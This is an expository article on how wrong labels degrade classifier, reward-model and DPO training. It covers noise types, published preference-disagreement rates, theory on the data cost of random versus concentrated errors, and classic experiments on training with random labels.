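# How much label noise degrades supervised and reward-model training

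## What label noise is and how its effect is measured

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in a machine-learning model's training data. For example, a photograph of a cat is labeled "dog", or a rater who meant to choose the first of two chatbot answers clicks on the second. Nearly every large dataset contains such errors because people, web scrapers and other models produce labels quickly and in bulk. Ordinary training treats wrong labels the same as right ones. How much the errors degrade the model depends on how many there are and on whether they are random or follow a pattern that the model can learn.

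### Labels, preference pairs and their losses

In supervised learning, a labelled example pairs an input x, such as an image, with a label y, such as "cat". A classifier turns x into a probability for each possible class. Its usual training objective, the cross-entropy loss, is −log p(y | x), the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the recorded label. The loss is close to zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to lower the average loss. The formula uses only the recorded label, so an image of a cat labelled "dog" pushes the classifier towards "dog" as strongly as a correct "dog" label would at the same predicted probability.

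Chatbots get much of their final training from preference pairs. A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a record of which response an annotator preferred, where the annotator may be a person or another language model. Most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model: every response has a score r, and the probability that an annotator prefers response a to response b is σ(r(a) − r(b)). Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. A reward model is a network that learns these scores from the pairs. Meta's technical report *Llama 2* (2023) gives the standard loss for one pair, with y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one:

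−log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

This is cross-entropy again, with two classes. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model, or policy, to write responses that score highly.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. The argument, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, set out in full, starts from the policy that earns the most reward while staying close to a reference model π_ref, usually the model before preference training. That policy has a known form: it multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales. Solving for r gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and this term cancels when one subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The probabilities of the policy therefore define an implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), and the DPO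 loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with that quantity in the place of r:

−log σ( β log[π(y_c | x)/π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log[π(y_r | x)/π_ref(y_r | x)] )

The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model. In both preference losses, a wrong label swaps y_c and y_r, which reverses the sign of the difference inside σ.

### Kinds of noise

Symmetric noise is equally likely on every example and spreads evenly over the wrong classes, as when a script picks a fifth of the images at random and gives each a random wrong label. Real datasets seldom have this kind of noise, according to *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020), but it remains the main baseline in experiments. In class-conditional noise, which many papers call asymmetric, the probability of an error depends on the true class. The usual example uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in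 ten classes. Experimenters relabel some trucks as automobiles and swap the labels of some cats and dogs; *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (2023) does this with a probability of 40%. For a binary label such as a preference, a single number, the flip rate ε, is often enough to describe the noise. It is the probability that the recorded preference is reversed, and at ε = ½ the labels carry no information.

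Noise is instance-dependent when the probability of an error varies from one example to the next. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, write this probability as a function ρ(x) of the input and argue that noise in preference data is typically instance-dependent. Near-ties are the obvious example, because annotators are more likely to mislabel a pair when the responses are close in quality. In *Llama 2*, Meta's safety reward model agreed with the human label on 94.3% of its safety test pairs where annotators had called one response significantly better, and on 55.3% where they had called it negligibly better or were unsure. Some of that drop comes from the model's mistakes and some from unreliable labels, but we can't tell from these figures how much comes from each.

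A systematic error correlates with a recognisable feature of the example. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found two such features, position and length, when they asked language models to compare answers. On pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 picked whichever came first in 30% of cases and Claude-v1 in 75%. The researchers also padded 23 answers by restating the items of a list without adding information, and both Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time. A reward model scores each response separately and never receives the order of presentation, so position errors act as random noise in its training if the order was shuffled. It can still learn the length bias, because the text it receives includes the padding.

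Experiments on preferences often use a gold reward model, which researchers treat as the truth so that they know the error rate exactly. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, used one to produce three kinds of noise. Random noise flips each label with a fixed probability. Stochastic noise draws each label with a probability given by the logistic function of the gold score difference divided by a temperature, so a higher temperature yields more errors. Gaussian noise adds a normally distributed error to each gold score and then compares the noisy scores. Stochastic and Gaussian noise are instance-dependent because they flip near-ties most often.

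### Converting one noise level into another

Flipping 20% of labels creates more errors than replacing 20% with random labels. Some experiments always move the chosen labels to a different class, as in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026). Others draw the new label at random from all the classes, which sometimes restores the correct one. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives the true error rate as (C − 1)p/C when labels are replaced with probability p among C classes. Replacing 20% of labels therefore makes 18% of them wrong with ten classes, which is close to the stated figure, but only 10% wrong with two. Preference data has two-way labels, so even 100% replacement yields an error rate of only 50%.

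Another convention keeps the original labels and adds random ones. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added α randomly labelled examples for each clean one. Their most extreme case was α = 100 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in ten classes. For every clean label there are 100 random ones, on average 10 for each digit. The correct digit therefore has 11 labels out of 101, or 10.9%, and each wrong digit has 10, or 9.9%. About 89% of the labels are wrong, but the correct class is still the most frequent by one percentage point, and a convolutional network still passed 90% test accuracy. This gives the same mix of labels as replacing a fraction p = α/(1 + α) of them with random ones, here 99%. For a preference dataset, the same arithmetic gives a flip rate of 25% at α = 1 and 49.5% at α = 100.

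The error rate alone also doesn't show how many correct labels remain. With 1,000 clean digits and α = 10, the dilution design produces 11,000 training examples, of which about 2,000 have the correct label and 9,000 a wrong one. Corrupting the same proportion, 82%, of the original 1,000 labels would leave about 180 correct. Rolnick and colleagues criticised earlier work for not separating the loss of correct examples from the addition of wrong ones, and found that the loss did more harm. Experiments that flip the labels of existing preference pairs combine the two changes, because each added error replaces a correct label.

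The stated noise rate can also be misleading for multi-label data, where one image may show several defects or none. Most possible labels are negative, so flipping a fixed share of the positives changes few labels in total. *When the Small-Loss Trick is Not Enough* (2024) therefore counts only the labels that the noise injection actually inverted.

### Noise on top of noise

Injected errors usually land on labels that already contain some. Suppose that a share b of a preference dataset is wrong and an experimenter flips a random share a. A label ends up wrong if it was wrong and escaped the flip, with probability b(1 − a), or if it was right and the flip hit it, with probability a(1 − b). The sum is

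b + a − 2ab

If 25% of labels are already wrong and 20% of all labels are then flipped at random, the error rate becomes 35%, not 45%, because one flip in four corrects a label that was wrong. This calculation holds only if the flips are independent of the existing errors, which a random number generator ensures. The existing errors can follow any pattern.

*PLC-DPO* (2026) flips 5 to 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses rated by a language model, without relabelling the data first. The "0%" condition in an experiment of this type is the original dataset, including any labels that were already wrong. If 6% of the original labels were wrong, the 30% condition really contained about 32% wrong labels; if 25% were wrong, it contained 40%. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by having the gold reward model label new pairs of responses before they corrupted any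 labels, but the labels they treated as correct were therefore also the output of a trained network.

The same formula connects two definitions of noise that are easy to confuse. Gao and colleagues call a preference noisy if it contradicts the order of the gold scores. Chowdhury and colleagues first draw a preference from the Bradley–Terry model and count only later flips as noise. If the better response leads by one point, annotators who behave as Bradley–Terry assumes will choose the worse one 27% of the time, even without flips. Flips at a rate of ε = 10% raise this to 32%, so on such pairs 10% noise by Chowdhury and colleagues' definition is 32% noise by Gao and colleagues' definition.

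### Published disagreement rates in preference data

Gao and colleagues collected figures from earlier work and concluded that 20 to 40% of the preferences used in training are noisy, a range other authors often repeat. The main figures come from Zheng and colleagues, *Llama 2* and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). *RLAIF vs. RLHF* compared human feedback with AI feedback from Google's PaLM 2.

| Disagreement | Whose preferences | Compared with | Source |
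|---|---|---|---|
| 19% without ties, 37% with ties | Human judges, MT-Bench questions | Other human judges | Zheng and colleagues |
| 15% without ties, 34% with ties | GPT-4, MT-Bench questions | Human judges | Zheng and colleagues |
| 22% | PaLM 2, summaries of Reddit posts | Human labels given with high confidence | *RLAIF vs. RLHF* |
| 28–31% | PaLM 2, Anthropic dialogues | Human labels | *RLAIF vs. RLHF* |
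| 41–42% | GPT-4, Meta's test pairs | Human labels | *Llama 2* |
| 36–37% | Meta's reward models, Meta's test pairs | Human labels | *Llama 2* |

None of these rows compares a label with an established truth. The first measures disagreement between judges, 58 people who were mostly graduate students, although Gao and colleagues describe it as the error rate of crowd workers. The judges could also choose a tie, which makes three possible answers and puts chance agreement at 33%, so the 37% is not a flip rate. In the remaining rows, a model and a human label differ, and either could be wrong. The last row is the test error of trained reward models, which combines wrong labels with whatever the models failed to learn.

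If two annotators err independently with the same probability e, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), which is the formula for combined noise with a = b = e. On that assumption, 19% disagreement means that each annotator is wrong about 11% of the time. This estimate can be too low when annotators make the same mistakes. If both wrongly prefer the longer answer, for example, they agree, so their error isn't counted. Raw agreement also overstates reliability, because two annotators choosing between two answers at random would agree half the time. For human annotators on MT-Bench, *Rating Roulette* (2025) found raw agreement of 0.827 but only 0.478 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement.

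Newer figures vary even more. *TaP* (2025) reports about 80% agreement among its human annotators, compared with a more usual 60 to 75%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat their judgements after three days. They chose the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and in 17 of 29 where the first preference had been slight. If both sessions were equally error-prone, 32% disagreement corresponds to a 20% error rate in each, but this estimate is rough because there were so few comparisons.

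Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels likely to be wrong, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39.0% of HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons) and 47.8% of SHP, which derives from Reddit votes. The two high figures are unlikely to be true flip rates. If 47.8% of the SHP labels had been flipped at random, no model could agree with more than about 52% of them, but the helpfulness reward model in *Llama 2* agreed with 80.0%. Pan and colleagues may have scored each response separately, since their HH-RLHF sample is exactly twice the number of training pairs. This could partly explain the high figures, because a response that lost its comparison can still be good.

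Robotics is a rare case in which human preferences can be checked against a known reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that in two simulated tasks with a robot hand, 60% and 55% of human preferences contradicted the task's reward. Random choices would contradict it about 50% of the time, so the annotators may well have been judging something else.

### Measuring the damage

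The standard measure for a classifier is clean test accuracy, the share of correctly labelled held-out examples that it classifies correctly. For a reward model it is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response receives the higher score. Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the scores, and in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) flipped labels shrank that gap well before they changed accuracy much. For a finished policy, most papers report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's response to a comparison response. Gao and colleagues use the gold reward model as the judge and the model before preference training as the comparison, while *RLAIF vs. RLHF* uses human judges. A win rate of 50% means that the judge prefers each model equally often. No fixed rule converts between differences in pairwise accuracy and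 differences in win rate.

All of these measures need reliable test labels. If a share t of binary test labels is randomly flipped, a model with true accuracy A will appear to have accuracy A(1 − t) + (1 − A)t. With t = 25%, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 70% and one that is right 80% of the time scores 65%, so the measured gap is 5 points instead of 10. Noise in the test set therefore makes training noise look less harmful than it is.

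Systematic errors in the test labels can reverse the comparison, which is worse than blurring it. If the test labels favour long answers for the same reason as the training labels, a model that has learned the bias scores higher for it. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, searched the HH-RLHF test set for wrong labels and had a language model confirm the candidates. On the confirmed errors, preference-trained models disagreed with the recorded label 73 to 83% of the time, and the benchmark counted each disagreement as a mistake by the model.

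## Why random errors average out and patterned errors do not

Suppose 100 people label the same photograph of a cat, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a dog. About 90 of the labels will be "cat", so the majority label will be correct. Training on many similar photographs works in much the same way, because the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones and have more influence on the model. But if something about this cat makes all 100 people call it a dog, the majority label will be wrong, and asking another 100 people won't help.

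### Random flips with two classes

Let p(x) be the probability that the correct label of input x is "cat". It can lie between 0 and 1 because some photographs are ambiguous. Now let a random process reverse each label with probability ε. The recorded label is "cat" if it was "cat" and stayed, or if it was "dog" and flipped, so its probability is

p̃(x) = (1 − ε)p(x) + ε(1 − p(x))

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives

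p̃(x) − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p(x) − ½)

*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives how random flips affect the difference p(x) − ½, where p(x) is the probability that the correct label for input x is "cat" rather than "dog". "Cat" is the better guess when the difference is positive and "dog" when it is negative. Flipping each label with probability ε multiplies the difference by 1 − 2ε, which doesn't change its sign as long as ε is below ½. With 20% flips, an input whose label should be "cat" 90% of the time has that label 74% of the time, so "cat" is still the better guess. The classifier that makes the fewest errors on an unlimited supply of noisy labels is therefore also the best one on correct labels.

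Randomly flipping 20% of the labels preserves the order of the responses but shrinks the gaps between their scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a two-point lead wins 88% of comparisons. With the flips, it wins 73%, which corresponds to a lead of about one point. Even a very large lead would appear to be no more than about 1.4 points, because the better response can't win more than 80% of the recorded comparisons.

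The training loss shows where this shrinkage comes from. Let z be the model's score in favour of the correct label and ℓ(z) the loss. With flips, the average loss is (1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z), which is the same as

(1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + ε[ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z)]

The first term is the ordinary loss, scaled down. For the logistic loss, which reward models and DPO use, the second term is smallest at z = 0 and grows in both directions. Random flips therefore penalize confident predictions. Some robust losses avoid this penalty by keeping ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) constant.

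### The cost in data

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out how much data a learner needs when labels are randomly wrong. Their learner chooses from a finite list of rules. If every label were correct, it could discard any rule that a single example contradicts. With noisy labels this would soon eliminate the correct rule too, so the learner instead picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

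By the earlier formula for noise on top of noise, a rule that is wrong on a share d of inputs disagrees with a noisy label at the rate d + ε − 2dε, which equals ε + (1 − 2ε)d. The correct rule has d = 0, so it disagrees at the rate ε, and every other rule disagrees more often on average. Noise reduces the gap between the correct rule and another rule from d to (1 − 2ε)d. The learner doesn't need to know ε in advance, because the lowest disagreement rate on the list estimates it.

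Random fluctuations in an average of n labels shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many labels. In general, noise multiplies the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)².

| Flip rate ε | Signal factor 1 − 2ε | Labels needed, relative to clean data | Clean labels that 10,000 noisy ones are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times | 6,400 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times | 3,600 |
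| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times | 1,600 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times | 400 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times | 100 |

These multipliers are approximate. They are most accurate when the clean labels are themselves close to 50/50, as with preferences between similar responses. When clean labels are never ambiguous, one contradiction is enough to reject a rule if there is no noise, so adding noise increases the number of examples needed by more than the table shows. According to *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise*, the same scaling holds for infinite classes of limited complexity, where the number of examples that suffices grows as 1/(½ − ε)², apart from logarithmic factors.

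*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) extended the analysis to losses used in practice, corrected for a known noise rate. When both classes have the same error rate ε, the model-complexity term in its error bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε). Such terms typically fall as 1/√n with n training examples, so offsetting the factor takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data. Chowdhury and colleagues obtained the same factor for a version of DPO with a similar correction. Random verifier mistakes shrink the difference in reward between right and wrong answers in the same way.

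### Unequal error rates and more than two classes

If one class is mislabelled more often than the other, the best guess can change for ambiguous inputs. Natarajan and colleagues give a formula for the new cut-off. Suppose that 30% of cats are labelled "dog" and 10% of dogs are labelled "cat". A classifier trained on unlimited data of this kind answers "cat" only if the true probability of a cat exceeds (½ − 0.1)/(1 − 0.3 − 0.1), or 67%. When that probability is between 50% and 67%, the classifier answers "dog" even though "cat" is more likely, and more data doesn't correct this. It still classifies clear-cut photographs correctly as long as both error rates are below one half.

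With K classes and symmetric noise at an error rate e, the correct label keeps a share 1 − e of the total, and the K − 1 wrong labels divide e equally. The correct label is the most common one as long as 1 − e is greater than e/(K − 1), which means

e < (K − 1)/K

If errors are spread evenly across the wrong classes, the correct label remains the most common until the error rate reaches 50% with two classes, 90% with ten and 99% with a hundred. With ten classes and 80% wrong labels, the correct class still has 20% of the labels and each wrong class has 8.9%. Rolnick and colleagues' most extreme digit experiment, with about 89% wrong labels, was just below the ten-class threshold. But if every wrong label on a "3" is an "8", then "8" becomes the most common label for 3s once the error rate passes 50%, regardless of how many other classes there are.

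Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, turned this counting argument into a theorem about trained classifiers. They prove that under symmetric noise below (K − 1)/K, the classifier's error approaches the lowest achievable rate as the number of examples grows, even without any correction for the noise. The noise leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged at every input, so a classifier with accurate estimates of the noisy label probabilities picks the right class. The theorem assumes that the total absolute error of these estimates, averaged over inputs, shrinks to zero as the data grows. Earlier work had proved this for certain networks with fewer parameters than training examples, and for certain larger ones with a suitable initialisation, step size and number of training steps. The guarantee therefore covers only networks that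 meet these conditions, which is a much narrower claim than the title suggests.

### The same error rate, scattered and concentrated

Suppose the task is to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 photographs, with 1,000 of each of five cat breeds and five dog breeds, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If the errors fall at random, each breed has about 900 correct labels and 100 wrong ones. If instead all 1,000 chihuahuas are labeled "cat" and the other 9,000 labels are correct, the error rate is still 10%.

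A classifier might recognise each breed and give it the most common label among its training photographs. With scattered errors, the chance that it gets a particular breed wrong is 2.8% after three photographs of that breed, 0.9% after five and 0.03% after eleven. With concentrated errors, it gets chihuahuas wrong from the first photograph onwards, and more data only raises its estimated probability of "cat". After n chihuahua photographs, all labelled "cat", a simple estimate of that probability is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which gives 80% after three photographs, 92% after eleven and 99.9% after 1,000.

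The signal factor explains the difference. In the scattered case, it is 0.8 for every breed. In the concentrated case, it is 1 for nine breeds and −1 for chihuahuas, which also averages 0.8. The overall error rate therefore doesn't show whether a dataset needs 1.6 times as many labels or trains a model to give the wrong answer on a tenth of the inputs.

As with length bias, test labels with the same errors reward the mistake: the classifier that calls chihuahuas cats scores 100%, while a perfect classifier scores 90%. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) relates the error on noisy labels to the true error R through the covariance between the noise rate and the places where the classifier is right. For two classes, with ε(x) for the error rate at input x and ε̄ for its average, the relation becomes

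error on noisy labels = ε̄ + (1 − 2ε̄)R − 2 Cov(ε(x), wrong(x))

where wrong(x) is 1 if the classifier is wrong at x and 0 if it is right. Uniform noise makes the covariance zero, so lower error on noisy labels always means lower true error. In the chihuahua example the covariance is 0.09 for the classifier that has learned the mistake, and its measured error is 0.1 + 0.08 − 0.18 = 0.

If every chihuahua is labelled as a cat, no training method can find the mistake from the labels alone, because the dataset would look the same if chihuahuas really were cats. Results about adversarial noise, where an opponent decides which examples to corrupt, rely on this kind of ambiguity. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can reach arbitrarily high accuracy under random noise at any fixed rate below one half, but that in several adversarial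 models the noise rate is essentially a lower limit on the achievable error.

Many real errors lie between the two extremes, and their effect depends on the error rate among inputs that the model can tell apart from the rest. If the 10% of errors all fall on a quarter of the inputs, 40% of the labels there are wrong. The model can still learn the right answers for that quarter, but it needs about 25 times the usual amount of data. If the errors all fall on a fifth of the inputs, half the labels there are wrong and carry no information. If they are concentrated any further, most of the labels there are wrong and the model learns the wrong answers. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, noise on near-ties doesn't reach this point because their stochastic and Gaussian methods flip even the closest pairs less than half the time.

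A less capable model can avoid learning a patterned error. Suppose a training set contains 5,000 dogs, of which 4,000 are labelled "dog" and the other 1,000, all chihuahuas, are mislabelled. A classifier that recognises dogs but can't distinguish breeds learns the majority label, so it classifies chihuahuas correctly. A classifier that can distinguish breeds learns the wrong label for chihuahuas and misclassifies them.

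### How random noise can defeat a restricted model

Angluin and Laird's learner looks for the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels, but they proved that finding this rule can be computationally intractable, even for very simple kinds of rules. Practical methods instead minimise a smoother loss, usually a convex one, whose graph never curves downwards. Minimising such a loss doesn't always give the same protection against random noise.

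Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, showed that random label flips can make boosting fail. Boosting builds a classifier as a weighted vote of simple rules. Their counterexample has four training examples whose correct label is "positive". Each is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂). One is (1, 0), one is (γ, 5γ) and two are (γ, −γ), where γ is small and positive. The classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers "positive" if it is above zero, so setting w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 gets all four right. Long and Servedio proved that for any flip rate between zero and one half, and any convex loss of a broad type, there is a γ for which the weights with the lowest average loss get both copies of (γ, −γ) wrong. Neither stopping training early nor setting a fixed limit on the size of the weights prevents the failure.

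The penalty on confidence causes this. With the logistic loss, 10% flips and γ = 0.01, the loss is lowest at about w₁ = 2.3 and w₂ = 18.8. A much larger w₁ would make the score of the two copies, γ(w₁ − w₂), positive, but it would also give (1, 0) a very high score, which adds a large loss whenever the label of (1, 0) is flipped. A large w₂ raises the score of (γ, 5γ) and adds less loss, but it lowers the score of the copies to −0.16. Long and Servedio also ran three boosting algorithms on 100 datasets with a similar structure and 10% noise. Average training error was between 27% and 33%, although the noise alone would account for at most 10%.

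If the model could choose each score separately, it would give all four examples log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and classify them correctly. In *What killed the Convex Booster?*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) trace the failure to the linear model and show that boosting richer models, such as decision trees, finds the best classifier on the same data with the same losses at any noise level below one half. A reward model that trains only a final linear layer on fixed features is closer to Long and Servedio's case than one that trains every layer, but their result doesn't mean that a typical dataset would trigger the failure.

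### From unlimited data to a finite network

These guarantees describe the best fit to an unlimited supply of labels, or how quickly a learner approaches that fit. A real dataset usually contains each photograph or pair of responses once, with a single label, so errors can cancel only across similar inputs, and only if the model treats those inputs alike. A large network trained for many passes over the same data can instead learn the general rule and then fit the wrong labels as individual exceptions, which lowers the training loss further.

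Priebe and colleagues acknowledge that networks can memorise noisy labels in this way. In their experiments, image classifiers lost accuracy only slowly until symmetric noise approached the 90% threshold. But they trained for only three passes over MNIST and ten over CIFAR-10, which leaves little time for memorisation. They also did nothing to ensure the accurate probability estimates that their theorem requires.

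## Image classifiers trained on random labels

Image classifiers usually learn the general rule first and memorise individual wrong labels later, so the damage from label noise depends partly on when training stops. This explains how two well-known results can both hold. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers on entirely random labels, and the networks memorised nearly all of them. Rolnick and colleagues trained similar networks on data in which random labels far outnumbered clean ones, and these networks still recognised most new images, even though a network that can memorise any labels has no obvious reason to ignore the wrong ones.

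### Diluting clean labels with random ones

Rolnick and colleagues diluted each clean label with α random labels. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives their best network's result in the noisiest condition on each dataset. The shares of correct and wrong labels follow from the design.

| Dataset | Random labels per clean one | Labels for the correct class | Labels for each wrong class | Network | Test accuracy |
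|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 4-layer convolutional network | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 101-layer ResNet | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 16.8% | 0.08% | 18-layer ResNet | 70% (top-5) |

A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, and a ResNet is a convolutional network with shortcuts between layers, which make it possible to train a network with many layers. The ImageNet figure isn't comparable with the other two because it is top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses. The ImageNet condition is also easier than it sounds, because the wrong labels, about 83% of the total, are spread over 999 classes. The correct label is therefore about 200 times as common as any particular wrong one, compared with only 1.1 times on MNIST.

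Larger networks tolerated more noise. With 100 random labels per clean one on MNIST, a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached only 40% accuracy. Networks with one to four fully connected hidden layers lost accuracy more slowly as noise increased, and the convolutional network lost the least. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet tolerated noise better than convolutional networks with four or six layers. These networks differ in design as well as size, so size alone may not explain the results.

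The researchers also made some wrong classes more common than others. They used 20 random labels per clean one on MNIST, where uniform noise gives the correct class 14.3% of the labels and each wrong class 9.5%. They then raised the share of one wrong class in steps until it was as common as the correct one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the two classes were nearly tied. Noise that favoured randomly chosen classes did only slightly more harm than noise that favoured similar-looking ones. Priebe and colleagues found a similar threshold when they gave every mislabelled image the next class in the list, so that each class was mistaken for only one other. Their networks tolerated error rates up to about 50%, compared with about 90% when the errors were spread evenly.

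In a third experiment, Rolnick and colleagues diluted CIFAR-10 with randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 other classes. Accuracy fell only about half as much as with mislabelled CIFAR-10 images. Randomly labelled images of pure static did no measurable harm. A random label on a picture of a cat interferes with learning what cats look like, but static has little to do with any of the ten classes. Web searches return many irrelevant images, so a classifier trained on a dataset collected that way may be more accurate than the dataset's error rate suggests.

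### Clean data, batch size and learning rate

Rolnick and colleagues' networks needed more clean labels as the noise increased. On MNIST, a convolutional network needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy when there were 10 random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. The full training sets contained about 22,000 and 510,000 examples. Extra data beyond the required number improved accuracy very little.

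The averaging argument for random errors predicts roughly this pattern. With α random labels per clean one, the correct class leads each wrong class by 1/(1 + α) of the labels. The total number of labels needed to detect that lead grows as (1 + α)². Since 1/(1 + α) of them are clean, the number of clean labels needed should grow as 1 + α. Going from 10 to 50 random labels per clean one should take 4.6 times as many clean labels, and in the experiment it took about 5 times as many. Rolnick and colleagues describe the growth as slightly faster than linear.

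"Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise" attributes the networks' tolerance of random labels to gradient averaging. At each step, the training algorithm averages the gradients from a small batch of examples and uses the result to update the weights. Most of the paper's experiments used batches of 128. With 100 random labels per clean one, such a batch contains only one or two clean examples on average. The gradients from the random labels point in different directions and mostly cancel, but 128 examples are too few for them to cancel completely. They cancel more fully in larger batches, and accuracy on MNIST did rise with batch size in tests of batches from 32 to 256.

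To see what would happen with an infinitely large batch, the researchers removed the noisy labels and put their average effect into the loss. For an example whose correct class is c, with m classes and predicted probabilities p₁ to p_m, this noisy loss function is

−[1/(1 + α)] log p_c − [α/(m(1 + α))] (log p₁ + … + log p_m)

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, scaled down. The second penalises confidence, as random flips do with two classes. When Rolnick and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with this loss, accuracy didn't fall as α increased. The drop they had seen with real noisy labels therefore came from random variation between batches, not from the noise's average effect.

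"Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise" concludes that noise in large batches shrinks the gradient without changing its direction. This is exactly true only when the network gives every class the same probability, as it roughly does at the start of training. With α uniformly random labels per clean label, the gradient with respect to the class scores is then the clean gradient divided by 1 + α. Later in training, the gradient from the random labels counteracts confident predictions, but the correct class still gets the highest probability. With ten classes and α = 20, the loss is lowest when the network gives the correct class 14.3% and each of the others 9.5%, matching each class's share of the labels.

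The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, matters for a similar reason, since many small steps average over more examples than a few large ones. On CIFAR-10, the best learning rate for clean data made training unstable once there was noise, and the best rate fell as the noise increased. Rolnick and colleagues argue that noise reduces the effective batch size, and recommend larger batches and lower learning rates for noisy data.

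### Limits of the dilution experiments

Dilution adds randomly labeled images without removing any clean ones, but in practice a higher error rate usually means fewer correct labels. MNIST has 60,000 training images. If 50 out of every 51 had random labels, about 1,200 clean ones would remain, far fewer than the 10,000 that the convolutional network needed at that ratio. The claim that deep learning tolerates "massive" noise therefore holds only when the dataset is large enough to include enough clean labels.

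Rolnick and colleagues also trained separate models with several learning rates at each noise level and reported the one that performed best. This choice would be hard to make without clean labels. At 100 random labels per clean one, a difference of ten percentage points in true accuracy would shrink to only 0.1 points on equally noisy validation labels, and detecting it would require a very large validation set.

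In most of the experiments, each image appeared once with its correct label and many more times with random ones. No classifier can memorise contradictory labels for the same picture. The best it can do is reproduce their proportions, and the correct class is still the most common. To check whether this mattered, the researchers trained on 2,500 correctly labelled MNIST images and gave the random labels to other images. The results were almost the same. But MNIST has too few images to take that check beyond about 23 random labels per clean one, and handwritten digits are easy to classify, so the check does not show what would happen with photographs.

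The noise was also independent of the particular image, so nobody chose the errors to do harm, and no recognisable group of images had all its labels wrong. Even under these favourable conditions, Rolnick and colleagues found that clean labels always gave better results than the same number of noisy ones.

### Networks that fit completely random labels

Zhang and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and left the training settings unchanged. A small version of Inception, a convolutional network by Google, reached 100% accuracy on the 50,000 training images but only 9.8% on the test images, about the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training images, and its test accuracy was 85.8%. Training on random labels took longer, but only by a small constant factor.

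On ImageNet, a larger Inception network learned 95.2% of more than a million labels assigned at random from 1,000 classes. Two standard measures against overfitting, dropout (which switches off randomly chosen units during training) and weight decay (which keeps the weights small), only reduced this to 91.2%. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels for n examples with d input values each.

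*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that these experiments show only that the architecture by itself can't explain why deep networks generalise, not that they fail to generalise. The same network with the same settings generalises well from one set of labels and not at all from another. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as an open question why a perfect fit to the training data is so often harmless.

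Zhang and colleagues' main experiment used completely random labels, which contain no information about the correct class, so it doesn't test whether a network can learn the correct classes when only a small majority of the labels are correct. Their experiments with partly random labels come closer to testing this. They randomized a share of the CIFAR-10 labels, from none to all, and trained networks to 100% training accuracy at every noise level. Test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, reaching 90%, the rate for guessing, when all the labels were random. Accuracy fell much more slowly in Rolnick and colleagues' experiments, but they kept all the clean labels and mostly gave each image many conflicting ones.

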